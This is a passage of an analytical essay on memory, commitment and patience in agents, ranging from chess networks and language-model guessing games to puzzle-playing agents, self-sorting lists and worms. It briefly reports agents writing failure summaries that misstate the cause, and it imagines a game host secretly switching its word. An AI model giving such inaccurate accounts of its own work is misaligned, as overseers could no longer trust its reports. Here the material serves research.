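Each of these moves is rated optimal because the agent can still win afterwards, but the ratings don't depend on how long winning takes. If a win in $k$ moves is worth $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ below 1, an agent that always picks the move with the highest value gets closer to winning with every move. Without discounting, a move that makes progress can have the same value as one that only postpones the win, so always picking a move with the highest value doesn't guarantee a win.

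One solution is therefore to make the value of a win fall with the distance to checkmate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, checkmate in three moves is worth 0.970 and checkmate in five is worth 0.951, which favours the faster one. The difference must be large enough for the network to detect. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are 0.997 and 0.995, which would fall into the same one of the 128 ranges. This solution requires no memory, because the position shows which win is closer. In the example, once the piece has moved to 1, it is two steps from one end and four from the other.

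The other solution is for the agent to remember its first direction and use it to break ties. This is a mild form of commitment, because the earlier choice decides between options that a fresh comparison ranks equally. Adding the earlier moves to the network's input would probably not be enough, since the recorded ratings would still not favor continuing a plan.

Ruoss and colleagues used a different workaround. When the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, they used Stockfish to choose among them. Stockfish distinguishes checkmate in three from checkmate in five, so it in effect supplies the missing information about distance. This problem doesn't arise for Leela's network in the sacrifice puzzles because only one move wins at each step.

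### When control based on prediction develops

*Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* (Lago, 2026) examines how an agent learns when to react to what it senses and when to act on predictions, which Lago calls prospective control. The work models how infants learn to move, but uses a very small task in which a simulated arm moves a cursor along a horizontal line to a dot. At low demand, the dot is far away and the cursor only has to end up near it. At high demand, the dot is close but the cursor has to stop precisely.

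A component called a gate combines information from a window of recent steps and produces a number between 0 and 1 representing confidence in prospective control. Lago expected prediction to work better at low demand, where small errors don't matter, and measured how much this number differed between low and high demand. The difference was at most 0.010 for windows of up to 4 steps, then 0.045 for 8 steps, 0.113 for 16 and 0.192 for 32. Windows longer than 32 steps barely increased the difference.

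Lago describes this as a sharp threshold and links it to the roughly ten steps a predicted movement takes. The change looks more gradual in the numbers, and even the largest difference is modest. The results are still some evidence that an agent may need a record of recent steps to judge when to rely on prediction.

But the training largely determined this result. Lago supplied the correct actions and trained the gate towards preset values for how much it should favour prospective control at each level of demand. The experiment therefore shows how much recent history this gate needs to learn a given rule, but not that prospective control develops without such instruction. Very short windows also failed partly because of the gate's design. In Lago's formula, the demand signal only changes how the gate weights the steps in the window, so it has no effect in a one-step window, where that step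 always gets all the weight.

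## Experiments on commitment in language models

Leela's chess network starts afresh with every board. A language model also starts afresh at every turn of a conversation, but its input usually includes everything it and the user have written so far. If it says it has thought of a number or decided to wait, whether it later sticks to that number or decision depends on what carries over between turns.

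### What carries over between turns

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Software picks a token, either the one with the highest score or one at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Several things can persist from one turn to the next:

- **Weights.** These are the same in every conversation, so they hold no record of the current one.
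- **The visible conversation.** The model reads it again at each turn. The model's own earlier replies thus serve as external memory.
- **Cached computations.** Software often saves the intermediate results that the model calculated for earlier tokens. The weights and the text fully determine these results, so the cache saves time but adds no information.
- **Hidden text.** Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and some systems also keep notes. If the software shows this text to the model again later, it is private memory. If the software deletes it after each reply, nothing remains.

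Only the visible and hidden text therefore count as memory of the current conversation.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. Suppose the user repeats this conversation many times, and the software always picks the highest-scoring token until the last question but picks at random after it. The text and the model's state are then identical in every run up to that question. If the answers differ, the random picks must have caused the difference, so the model can't have settled on a different number in each run beforehand.

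The model may have favoured 7 all along, but if so, it favoured 7 in every run. Shkolnikov raises the same problem about an experiment by Luo and colleagues, who asked a model at different points in a guessing game what secret it had chosen. The answers changed, and Luo and colleagues interpreted this as a change in the model's belief about its secret. But each question adds text, and the model may have worked out an answer only after reading that text.

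### Why the host of a guessing game needs private memory

In the game Hangman, a host chooses a secret word and a player guesses letters. After each guess, the host shows where the letter occurs or replies that it doesn't. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a host whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can't play properly. If $H$ is the conversation so far and $x$ is the player's latest guess, such a host draws its reply $y$ from a distribution that depends on nothing else:

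$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H, x)$$

The argument goes as follows:

1. Until the player has enough clues, at least two words fit the conversation. Suppose the host has shown _A_E, and both GAME and CAKE are possible.
2. The player guesses M. If the word is GAME, the host must show _AME. If the word is CAKE, it must reply that there is no M.
3. The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the host has the same probability of giving each reply in both.
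4. The host therefore can't be certain to give the right reply in both cases. If it picks at random, it will sometimes be wrong.

Baldelli and colleagues conclude that a host without private memory can't stay consistent with one word while the conversation leaves that word open. That conclusion is slightly too strong. A program that always uses GAME would be consistent without any memory, and a player who didn't know the program couldn't work out the word from the conversation. But the word would be the same in every game, and anyone with a copy of the program could find it. A program could also write its word into the conversation in a code that only it can read, which would turn the conversation into external memory. So without private memory, either someone who knows how the program works can determine the word from the visible text, or the word isn't fixed yet.

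This argument applies however capable the model is, but not if the software keeps the model's hidden reasoning and shows it to the model at the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning, and that ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3 and Claude with Sonnet 4.5 all failed as Hangman hosts.

### Testing the host by splitting the conversation

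Baldelli and colleagues also measured how often models keep a secret fixed. A simple program played Hangman against the model for four turns. The researchers then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all fitted the clues. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four.

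The copies matter because a model could otherwise make up its secret during the questioning. After saying yes to GAME, it could use that answer to say no to everything else. Separate copies prevent this because none of them contains the answers given in the others.

In another task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered a medical student's questions about symptoms. The researchers tested two sizes each of the open models GPT-OSS and Qwen3, running 50 conversations for each combination of task, model and type of memory. The table gives the range across these four models.

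| What the model has besides the visible conversation | Passed in Hangman | Passed as patient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| A system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Private notes that it rewrites when it chooses to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes that the software makes it update every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |

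Systems that retrieve facts from the conversation were little help in Hangman because the secret word had never appeared there. Private notes worked much better, though they typically took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full hidden reasoning needed. But the models did worse when they had to decide when to update their notes, so giving a model a place to keep notes isn't enough if the model doesn't use it.

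Notes also did not help the smaller Qwen3 model in the patient task. It passed only 18% of the time when it rewrote its notes in full, and at most 20% when it edited them in other ways. Its replies often named the illness to the student, which counted as a failure, so the model may have failed by revealing the illness rather than by forgetting it.

These results show that private memory lets a model keep a choice fixed when it has no incentive to change it. They don't test commitment in Bratman's sense, though a game of Hangman could. A host playing to win could switch from GAME to CAKE as soon as the player guesses M, without the player knowing. A researcher with access to the host's notes could detect the switch by comparing them before and after the guess.

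### Numbers, objects and a magic trick

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for hidden choices in 17 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They first asked each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model settles on a number before the question and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1:

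$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“Is it } i\text{?”}) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered no to almost every number, although they had supposedly chosen one. No is the most likely answer to any single guess, since a guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong, but it cannot be correct for all ten numbers.

However, a sum near 1 is weak evidence of a hidden choice. A model that says yes to every number 10% of the time would also reach 1. So would a reasoning model that picks a number only after hearing the question, as long as the question doesn't influence its pick. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, mainly because it said yes to 7 in about 60% of conversations. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, its sum rose to 2.18 for 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the result near 1 was probably a coincidence.

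In their next experiment, they asked two models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A run ended when no object in a set of 60 fitted all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 runs, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of its runs.

Huang and colleagues' own checks only partly support their view that the main difficulty was keeping the object in mind. GPT-4o completed 21% of runs when they told it the object at every step, and 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on. Losing track of a hidden choice can't explain why it still contradicted itself in almost three quarters of runs when it had both the object and the rankings.

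The last experiment used a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, repeats the sequence, and carries out a series of moves without revealing any number. If the numbers are 3, 8, 2, 5, the row becomes 3, 8, 2, 5, 3, 8, 2, 5. Moving the first three numbers into the middle leaves a 5 at each end. The model sets the first 5 aside, and further moves remove everything except the last 5. The two numbers it names at the end should therefore match, whatever numbers it started with.

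Without written reasoning, nine of the eleven models with a score succeeded less than 6% of the time, and the best, LLaMA 3.1 405B, succeeded 26% of the time. Reasoning models did much better:

| Reasoning model | Matching numbers in the trick | Sum in the number game |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 0.640 |
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 0.205 |
| QwQ-32B | 90% | 0.005 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 0.030 |

These models could have succeeded at the trick without choosing numbers at the start, because the trick works with any numbers and the instructions are all in the conversation. A model can invent four numbers when it reaches the last question, work through the moves in its hidden reasoning, and give the right answer. Huang and colleagues also regard this reasoning as a workaround. Hidden reasoning helped much less in the number game, where there were no moves to reconstruct.

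### Remembering a failure without learning from it

In the guessing games, the models had no record of their choice. Agents on longer tasks often have a detailed record of what they did, which may or may not change what they do next. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six puzzle games played by looking at a screen and clicking or dragging. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 91.7% of the sets of levels. None of the agents completed the hard levels of one game, Bolt Unscrew, though a human player did.

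In Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws to release boards. A screw that comes out without releasing a board fills one of a few free holes, and the level is lost when no free holes remain. The game gives no warning, and further moves stop working. A move that looks like progress can use up a hole the player will need later, so the game tests foresight, much like Sokoban.

When only one free hole was left, about three quarters of the agents' moves filled it and ended the level. In 28 of 55 fatal moves, the agent justified the move by predicting that it would release a board. If those stated reasons are accurate, the agents made these 28 moves because they wrongly expected a later benefit, not because they were impatient and gave it up for an earlier one.

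Zhang and colleagues then took 24 failed attempts and restarted each from a solvable board. On each retry, the agent had either no record of the failure, the full history, or a summary it had written itself. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated part of the experiment with two other GPT-5.6 models. None of the 126 retries completed the level, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. Agents with the full history returned to it at least as often as those with no record.

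The summaries help explain why. All 24 attributed the failure to missed clicks or missing observations, and none mentioned that the free holes had run out. Fifteen included an instruction to continue the failed attempt. These agents had far more information about the past than the Bug2 algorithm stores, but none of that information ruled out the choice that had caused the failure.

Retries without any record of earlier attempts are strong evidence that agents did not keep reaching the same dead end out of commitment to a plan. Those agents had no earlier plan to stick to, yet they reached the same dead end about as often as agents with a record. The simplest explanation is that the same board led to the same mistaken judgement each time. Agents that followed a summary's advice to resume the failed attempt may be an exception.

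Better information improved some of the agents' behaviour. Without a hint, Sol recovered from only 8 of 24 dead ends, mostly because it treated rejected moves as missed clicks. When the researchers told it that the board was lost, it recovered from 23, but usually went on to build another dead end. The agents had already failed these difficult levels, so the experiment doesn't rule out that records of failure sometimes help. On another hard level, GPT-6 Astra, which could also write and run code, hit the same dead end in its first five attempts but succeeded on the eighth.

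### How long to keep a plan

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of memory from that of deliberation in *SPIKE*. Their agent plays 100 tasks from a benchmark based on the farming game *Stardew Valley*. A strategic controller analyses the situation and makes a short plan, and a reactive controller that uses less compute carries it out. The strategic controller plans again after a few moves, or sooner if the scene changes suddenly, progress stops, or actions keep failing.

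Even the simplest version of the "reactive" controller has some memory, since it receives recent observations and actions, its current subgoal, and summaries of failures. The extended memory adds a store of earlier situations and actions, plus a graph of what led to what. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Controller | Basic memory | Extended memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive only | 6.7% | 10.3% |
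| Strategic only | 12.7% | 16.3% |
| Both | 12.3% | 18.0% |

Extended memory added 3.6 percentage points with either controller, and replacing the reactive controller with the strategic one added 6 points with either kind of memory. A reactive controller with extended memory therefore still did worse than a strategic controller without it. The full system did slightly better than the strategic controller with extended memory, but the difference may be partly chance because each result comes from three runs. Its clearer advantage is that it used fewer tokens, about 168,000 per task compared with 305,000.

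The full system also has a limited form of commitment. Between plans, the reactive controller can make small corrections, such as walking round something, but it can't change the subgoal. In this respect, the system resembles the bold agents in Tileworld. When Jiang and colleagues made the system bolder by removing the regular return to the strategic controller and leaving only the other triggers, success fell from 18.0% to 11.6%. Reconsidering slightly more often than in the standard version didn't improve the results either.

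These tests do not show that the system resists temptation. It keeps its subgoal between plans because the designers did not let the reactive controller change it. When the strategic controller runs again, it can choose a different subgoal.

### Keeping an assigned goal

A person usually gives a language model agent its goal in the opening instructions. Goal drift is a gradual departure from that goal over a long task. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents drift because they have no lasting hidden state, so the latest text influences them too much. They cite 2025 work on goal drift by Rauno Arike and colleagues.

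The influence of recent text is a plausible cause of an agent's departure from its assigned goal, but the lack of hidden state is a less convincing one. Unlike the secret word in Hangman, the goal is normally in the text that the model reads at every turn, so the agent can depart from it even when it is available. This is closer to what happened when GPT-4o contradicted itself despite being told the object at every step. Private notes could help by repeating the goal or recording how to apply it, but so could a visible reminder. However, if a system shortens a long history by deleting old text, the agent may lose the goal itself.

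Suppose the instructions tell a purchasing agent to choose the supplier with the lowest emissions, and after 200 messages about costs, it picks a cheaper one with higher emissions. A researcher could put the same final choice to three agents:

- The original agent, with the instructions and all 200 messages.
- A new agent, with the instructions and a neutral description of the current offers.
- An agent with the full history and a reminder of the goal just before the choice.

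If all three agents choose the cheap supplier, the model probably gives the goal too little weight regardless of the history. If only the original agent does, the accumulated messages have weakened the goal's influence and the reminder has restored it. If only the new agent keeps to the goal, the history has an effect that the reminder doesn't correct. The history could also include the agent's own purchases. An agent that had already bought from the cheap supplier might continue to do so by following its own example, which would look like commitment to the wrong goal.

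### Stated patience and patience in action

Researchers can ask a language model whether it would prefer $100 now or $120 in a month. If it is indifferent, its monthly discount factor is 100/120, or about 0.83. They can then move both dates a year later to see whether the preference reverses, as it does under hyperbolic discounting. This measures only stated patience, because the model receives no money and doesn't wait. Its answer may reflect what people usually write about sensible saving.

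Patience in action requires a task like the pillar test, in which the model has to turn down the smaller reward at every turn. Suppose a model chooses to wait in 98% of single questions. If it makes the choice anew at each of 50 turns, with the same probability and independently each time, the chance that it waits to the end is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Nearly two thirds of the model's attempts would fail, although its answers to single questions look very patient. To succeed 95% of the time, it would need about a 99.9% probability of waiting at each turn. A stored decision could help if the model followed it without comparing the options again. Seeing its many earlier refusals of the reward in the conversation might have a similar effect, but the model could also treat them as a reason to stop waiting.

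LongPuzzleBench also compares what agents can state with what they do. A card explaining the games' rules raised the share of rules that GPT-5.6 Sol stated correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. It stated every rule correctly at the end of 16 sessions, but left levels unsolved in 7 of them. Knowing the rules is different from having a preference about time, but here too, a correct answer was a poor guide to behaviour over many moves.

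The same benchmark recorded how often agents gave up before finishing. When they could act only through the screen, GPT-5.6 Terra abandoned 56% of its episodes, GPT-6 Luna abandoned 69%, and GPT-6 Astra abandoned none. These rates measure persistence, but they are not a pure measure of patience. Agents did not get a smaller, earlier reward for quitting, and some may have stopped because they thought they had finished or that the level was impossible.

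Asking an agent afterwards why it waited doesn't show whether an earlier decision helped it wait. The agent may say it decided at the start to hold out for the larger reward, but it produced that explanation after reading the question, as in Shkolnikov's number example. A researcher could test this better by letting an agent record its decision in private notes, deleting only that line halfway through the wait, and comparing the agent with one whose notes lost an unrelated line. If deleting the decision makes the agent more likely to take the smaller reward, the stored decision was helping it wait.

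## What patient or persistent behaviour shows about agency

If researchers can edit an agent's notes, they can delete a stored decision and see whether the agent still waits. Often, though, observers can see only the behaviour, and they disagree about how much agency it reveals. One disputed case comes from research on basal cognition, which looks for simple forms of memory, decision-making and problem-solving in cells and other systems without brains. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) reported delayed gratification in lists of numbers that sort themselves.

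### Numbers that sort themselves

A sorting program normally rearranges a whole list from above. Zhang and colleagues instead made each number a "cell" that moves by itself, as a simple model of how organs end up in the right order along an animal's body. All the cells in a list usually followed the same one of three rules:

- Under the bubble rule, a cell compares itself with its neighbours. It swaps with the left one if its own value is smaller, or with the right one if its own value is larger.
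- Under the insertion rule, a cell can see everything to its left but can swap only with its left neighbour. It does so if the cells to its left are already in order and its own value is smaller than its neighbour's.
- Under the selection rule, a cell stores a target position, which is the leftmost place at first. It swaps with the cell there if that cell's value is larger. If that cell's value is smaller, it moves its target one place to the right.

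The researchers also "froze" some cells, so that these cells never started a swap. In one version, other cells could still move the frozen ones, and in another, nothing could.

Their score, sortedness, is the percentage of cells with a larger value than the cell to their left (the first cell always counts). When sortedness falls and then rises again, the index of delayed gratification is

$$D = \frac{\Delta S_{\text{rise}} - \Delta S_{\text{fall}}}{\Delta S_{\text{fall}}}$$

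For example, if sortedness falls from 60% to 50% and then climbs to 80%, the fall is 10 points, the rise is 30, and $D = 2$. A caption in the same paper defines the index as the rise divided by the fall, which would give 3. The two versions always differ by 1, so they show the same trends.

Zhang and colleagues recognised that something moving at random will also lose ground at times and regain it. Their control was to vary the number of frozen cells. If the falls are a way of getting round obstacles, they reasoned, the index should increase with the number of obstacles. The averages over 100 runs did increase for two of the rules:

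| Frozen cells | Bubble | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

The selection rule showed no clear trend. Ordinary bubble and insertion sorting, which a single program controls, showed the same kind of increase as the self-sorting lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these two methods backtrack more when they meet defective cells, and that the backtracking isn't random wandering.

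### The case for judging by behaviour

The rules include no instruction for dealing with a frozen neighbour and no way for a cell to check whether its last move worked. Zhang and colleagues therefore call them open-loop, meaning they use no feedback. Each cell does sense other cells before it moves, but it has no information about how well sorted the whole list is. The researchers suggest that such a system can get past obstacles either through randomness or through having many separate parts that keep working when some fail. Since their rules are deterministic, they attribute the cells' success at getting past obstacles to the separate parts, and say they have not yet studied randomness.

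Zhang and colleagues draw on the psychologist William James to argue that this is a competence. Two magnets separated by a piece of wood press against it and never go round it, whereas Romeo will find another way to reach Juliet. On this view, intelligence is the ability to reach the same goal by different means, whatever the system is made of, and a goal is a state that the system has some ability to reach despite disturbances. Zhang and colleagues accept that everything the lists do follows from the rules, but they argue that people who know the rules may still fail to predict the behaviour, and that underestimating a system's abilities can be as harmful as overestimating them.

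Michael Levin also co-wrote *From reinforcement learning to agency* (Seifert, Sealander and colleagues, 2024), which develops the same approach. It places systems on a scale by the most efficient way to predict and control them. To change what a clock does, one has to rebuild it. A thermostat-like circuit needs only a new setpoint, an animal can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. One example is an experiment on tadpoles with scrambled faces. Their eyes, jaws and other organs moved along unusual paths and stopped in the right places, producing largely normal frogs.

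This framework is mostly qualitative, so Seifert and colleagues propose combining it with reinforcement learning, which describes an agent by its states, actions, rewards and discount factor. They hope this will help explain how a collective learns something that none of its parts could. For example, when a rat learns to press a lever for food, the cells in its paw touch the lever and those in its gut receive the food, but only the whole rat associates pressing the lever with getting food.

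Describing a system this way requires the observer to say what its reward is. Whether the sorting lists delay gratification depends on which reward the observer chooses.

### Falls in sortedness without a sacrifice

One published objection concerns a different result in the same paper. When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed different rules, those with the same rule tended to cluster. *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a short forum post by vladiim, argues that once each cell acts by itself, the study is of an agent-based system rather than the original algorithm, and that such systems were already well known to produce complex patterns from simple rules. This objection is mainly about novelty and has little bearing on delayed gratification, which the centrally controlled versions also showed.

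The remaining objections in this discussion of the lists are original analysis, not published criticism. They follow from the paper's rules and numbers, and most are easy to check by hand.

Take a list of four cells that follow the bubble rule, with none of them frozen:

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
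| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so $D = 1$. But each swap puts one pair in the right order and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the number of correctly ordered pairs rises at every step. An agent that earned a point for each pair it corrected would make exactly these swaps even with a discount factor of 0, which means that only immediate reward counts.

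The fall in sortedness is therefore a loss only by the observer's score. The detour round the U-shaped wall was similar, because the agent's straight-line distance to the target grew while its remaining path got shorter.

Such falls are also common. In a randomly ordered list, one in six of the swaps that the bubble rule calls for lowers sortedness, a third leave it unchanged, and half raise it (ignoring swaps at the two ends). As this would suggest, the index was already 0.24 for bubble lists without frozen cells. For insertion lists, the index without frozen cells was 92% of its value with three frozen cells.

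The increase with frozen cells still needs an explanation, but bubble cells can't be going round them. If nothing can move a frozen cell, cells that swap only with their neighbours can't get past it, and the list splits into parts that sort separately. With 100 cells in random order and one, two or three frozen cells in random places, this should leave an average of 1.90, 3.67 or 5.35 cells, respectively, smaller than their left neighbour. Zhang and colleagues report 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37. If other cells can move a frozen cell, its neighbours swap with it, which explains why one such cell left no errors.

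The paper's example of going round an obstacle is a cell with value 3 that can't take the third place and takes the fourth instead. This seems to require a target position. Only selection cells have one, and the selection rule is the one that showed no clear trend.

A higher index doesn't necessarily mean more backtracking, either. Suppose sortedness falls from 60% to 50% and then rises to 100%, which gives $D = 4$. If it instead rises from 50% to 70%, falls to 60%, and then rises to 100%, the two falls give $D = 1$ and $D = 3$, an average of 2. The list that backtracked twice has the lower index. A plot in the paper does show several falls in lists with more frozen cells, which is more direct evidence of backtracking. But frozen cells change which swaps happen and in what order, so the curve could change even if no cell treats a frozen cell as an obstacle.

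The explanation in terms of separate parts is also incomplete, because the trend appeared in centrally controlled sorting too. Chance cannot be entirely ruled out either, because Zhang and colleagues ran each cell as a separate thread, a strand of a program that runs alongside others. The order in which a computer runs threads can vary, so chance may have affected the order of the swaps even though the rules contain no randomness.

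### Worms that pass up food

A worm that leaves food behind gives up something that matters to the worm itself, not just to an observer scoring its behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons. In *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans*, Haley, Chen and colleagues (2025) watched 50 worms for an hour each in an arena with 19 small patches of bacteria. The patches were about 20 times more dilute than the food the worms were used to.

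At first, the worms mostly left a patch within two minutes. Later, they stayed for up to tens of minutes, although all the patches were about equally dense. They slowed at the edge of a patch even on short visits, so they had evidently noticed the food. In further tests with 443 worms, those on patches of medium density made an average of about 5 to 19 exploratory visits before they settled, depending on the density, while those on the densest patches settled almost immediately. Worms also left and returned several times when there was only one patch in the arena.

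Haley and colleagues then modelled the probability that a worm stays to feed on a patch it has noticed:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1 d_{\text{now}} + b_2 t + b_3 d_{\text{prev}} + b_4 d_{\text{fed}}$$

Here $d_{\text{now}}$ is the density of the current patch, $t$ is the time the worm has spent off food since it last fed, $d_{\text{prev}}$ is the density of the patch it met just before, and $d_{\text{fed}}$ is the density of the patch it last fed on. The fitted values of $b_1$ and $b_2$ were positive, and those of $b_3$ and $b_4$ were negative. Worms were therefore more likely to stay on a patch if it was dense or if they had gone a long time without food, and less likely to stay if their recent patches had been dense.

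A model with only the current density predicted that worms would most often settle on the first patch, which they didn't. Adding the time off food helped a little, but the model matched the length of the delay only when it also included the earlier patches. The researchers then tested the fitted model on another 198 worms in arenas that mixed three densities. Without refitting, the model with the two history terms predicted the worms' choices better than the one without them. This is the stronger evidence of memory, because when all the patches in an arena are alike, a worm usually can't learn anything from the previous patch that it couldn't learn from the current one.

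Two further experiments support parts of the model. Worms that had gone three hours without food settled immediately, as the model predicts from $t$. Mutants with one type of sensory neuron impaired also settled immediately, even on dilute patches, and the density of the current patch influenced their choices less.

Haley and colleagues describe the worms as passing up available food for a chance of better food later, and relate this to delayed gratification. They suggest that either such behaviour takes less complex cognition than people thought, or people have underestimated the worm. They note that one could model the same data as decisions about when to leave a patch, with no separate decision to reject it, but they prefer to call the short visits rejections because the visits fall into two distinct groups, short and long.

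The results are good evidence that worms retain something about earlier patches, but weaker evidence that they anticipate later ones. A running average of past patch densities could produce this behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worm starts with an average of 200, moves it halfway towards the density of each patch it visits, and stays when a patch is at least half as dense as the average. On patches of density 10, the average before each visit is 200, 105, 57.5, 33.8, 21.9 and 15.9, so the worm leaves five patches and stays on the sixth. On patches of density 50, it leaves two and stays on the third. This hypothetical worm settles sooner on denser patches, as the real worms did, using only a record of past patches. That record might be just a slow change in how sensitive its neurons are.

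In the arenas with a single density, the worms also gained nothing by moving on, because no better patch existed. The same behaviour might have benefited them in surroundings where dense patches are close enough to be worth searching for.

### Checks before calling behaviour patient

The weaknesses in these two cases suggest five checks, though these are not an established test. Each check rules out a different explanation of why an agent waits or takes a detour.

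An agent that still succeeds after the obstacle moves is not just repeating a fixed sequence of actions that happens to suit one layout. For example, a program could swap the second and third cells of a list, then the first and second, then the third and fourth, without looking at any of them. It sorts 2 4 1 3 with the same dip in sortedness as the bubble rule. But it turns 3 1 4 2 into 4 3 2 1, which is in reverse order, whereas the bubble rule sorts both lists. An agent that passes this test may still be purely reactive, since a single reactive rule can work in many layouts.

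Removing the later reward tests whether an agent gives something up for that reward or would do so anyway. One can try this on the list 2 4 1 3 by freezing the 2 and the 3 so that nothing can move them. The 4 and the 1 still swap, which lowers the list's sortedness from 75% to 50%, and the list then stays at 2 1 4 3. The cells make the same swap whether or not a gain can follow, so they aren't giving up present order for the sake of future order.

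With an animal or a trained agent, this check works only if the agent can find out that the reward is gone, because waiting for a reward that somebody has secretly removed is not a mistake. For the worms, a fairer version would be to raise some of them only on dilute patches. If these worms still left the first few patches, recent experience of richer food couldn't be the reason.

To test whether an agent is relying on what it currently senses, an experimenter can hide the cue before the agent has to choose. If the agent still waits after a green light and takes the smaller reward after a red one, it must have kept some information about the colour. That information could be inside the controller, but it could also be in the agent's position or in a mark it has left. An agent that turned left after green could use its position to tell which light it saw.

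Resetting the agent's internal state helps to locate that information. If the agent still chooses correctly after the experimenter erases its memory, the information must be somewhere else. If it fails, the internal state mattered, but the reset may have damaged the controller. In a cleaner test, the experimenter gives the agent the internal state from a run with the other light and checks whether its choice changes to match.

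Even a real internal state may affect only how quickly an agent reaches an outcome. If someone reset a selection cell's target to the leftmost place, the cell would find smaller values there, move its target right again, and gradually return to where it was.

Comparing an agent with a chance baseline helps rule out accidental patience. An agent that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to take the smaller reward will wait five steps in one run out of 32 on average, so about six patient runs in 200 are not evidence of patience. The baseline should be as active as the agent and face the same obstacles. For the sorting lists, this would mean calculating the index for lists whose cells swap at random, with each number of frozen cells. Without this comparison, varying the number of frozen cells shows that the index depends on that number, but not that it rises more than it would by chance.

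An agent could pass all five checks with a compiled response, such as a learned rule to wait whenever yellow food is in view. The checks show whether its behaviour depends on the later reward and on its past, but not whether it works out the future while acting. Testing that requires changing the consequences of its actions or examining its internal workings.

### Accounts of agency that differ on memory

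Even people who agree on the results of such checks may disagree about whether the system is an agent. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, compares how several fields would describe a slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze. Control theorists would model its body as a network of tubes:

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho^*_i - \rho_i) + \beta\sum_{j}(\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

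Here $\rho_i$ is the density of living material in tube $i$, $\rho^*_i$ is its setpoint, and the sum is over the neighbouring tubes. Each density moves towards its setpoint and towards the densities of its neighbours. The equation has no memory beyond the current state and no representation of the goal, but control theorists consider this feedback enough for a minimal kind of agency.

According to Hallgren, cognitive scientists would probably deny that the slime mould is an agent, because it has no working memory, no long-term memory and no mental representation of what it is looking for. Developmental biologists would call it goal-directed, since they don't require explicit representation or central planning. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hallgren treats talk of agency as a way of modelling a system, justified if it predicts well for the purpose at hand. He therefore doesn't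 think that any one field is right and the others wrong.

If we judge models of behaviour by how well they predict, the choice to include memory isn't purely a matter of taste. The slime mould in the U-shaped trap escaped much less often when a coating hid its trail. A model that left out the trail would predict equal success with and without the coating, so a model has to include a record of the past to predict this detour, even though the record is outside the organism.

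Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid a single dividing line. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representing the surroundings, its own state and the available actions.
2. Having goals, or a value function, and directing resources towards them.
3. Assigning expected values to actions.
4. Choosing actions on that basis or by other criteria.
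5. Planning sequences of actions and monitoring its own progress.
6. Learning from differences between what it expected and what happened.
7. Doing all this more or less independently.

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor itself. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva, or a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room, is an agent of a limited kind. They reserve episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, for more sophisticated agents. Anticipation appears much earlier, since expected values are third on their list and learning depends on expectations.

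By this standard, the bubble list has a very low profile. It reliably reaches the sorted state, but its cells don't assign values to their moves, plan or learn. The worm has a higher profile, especially if its sensitivity to earlier patches reflects an expectation about food. Zhang and colleagues use a definition of a goal that is easier for the list to meet, because it requires only that the list can reach the sorted state despite disturbances. Someone who accepts that definition can still agree that the list doesn't give up anything to reach that state.

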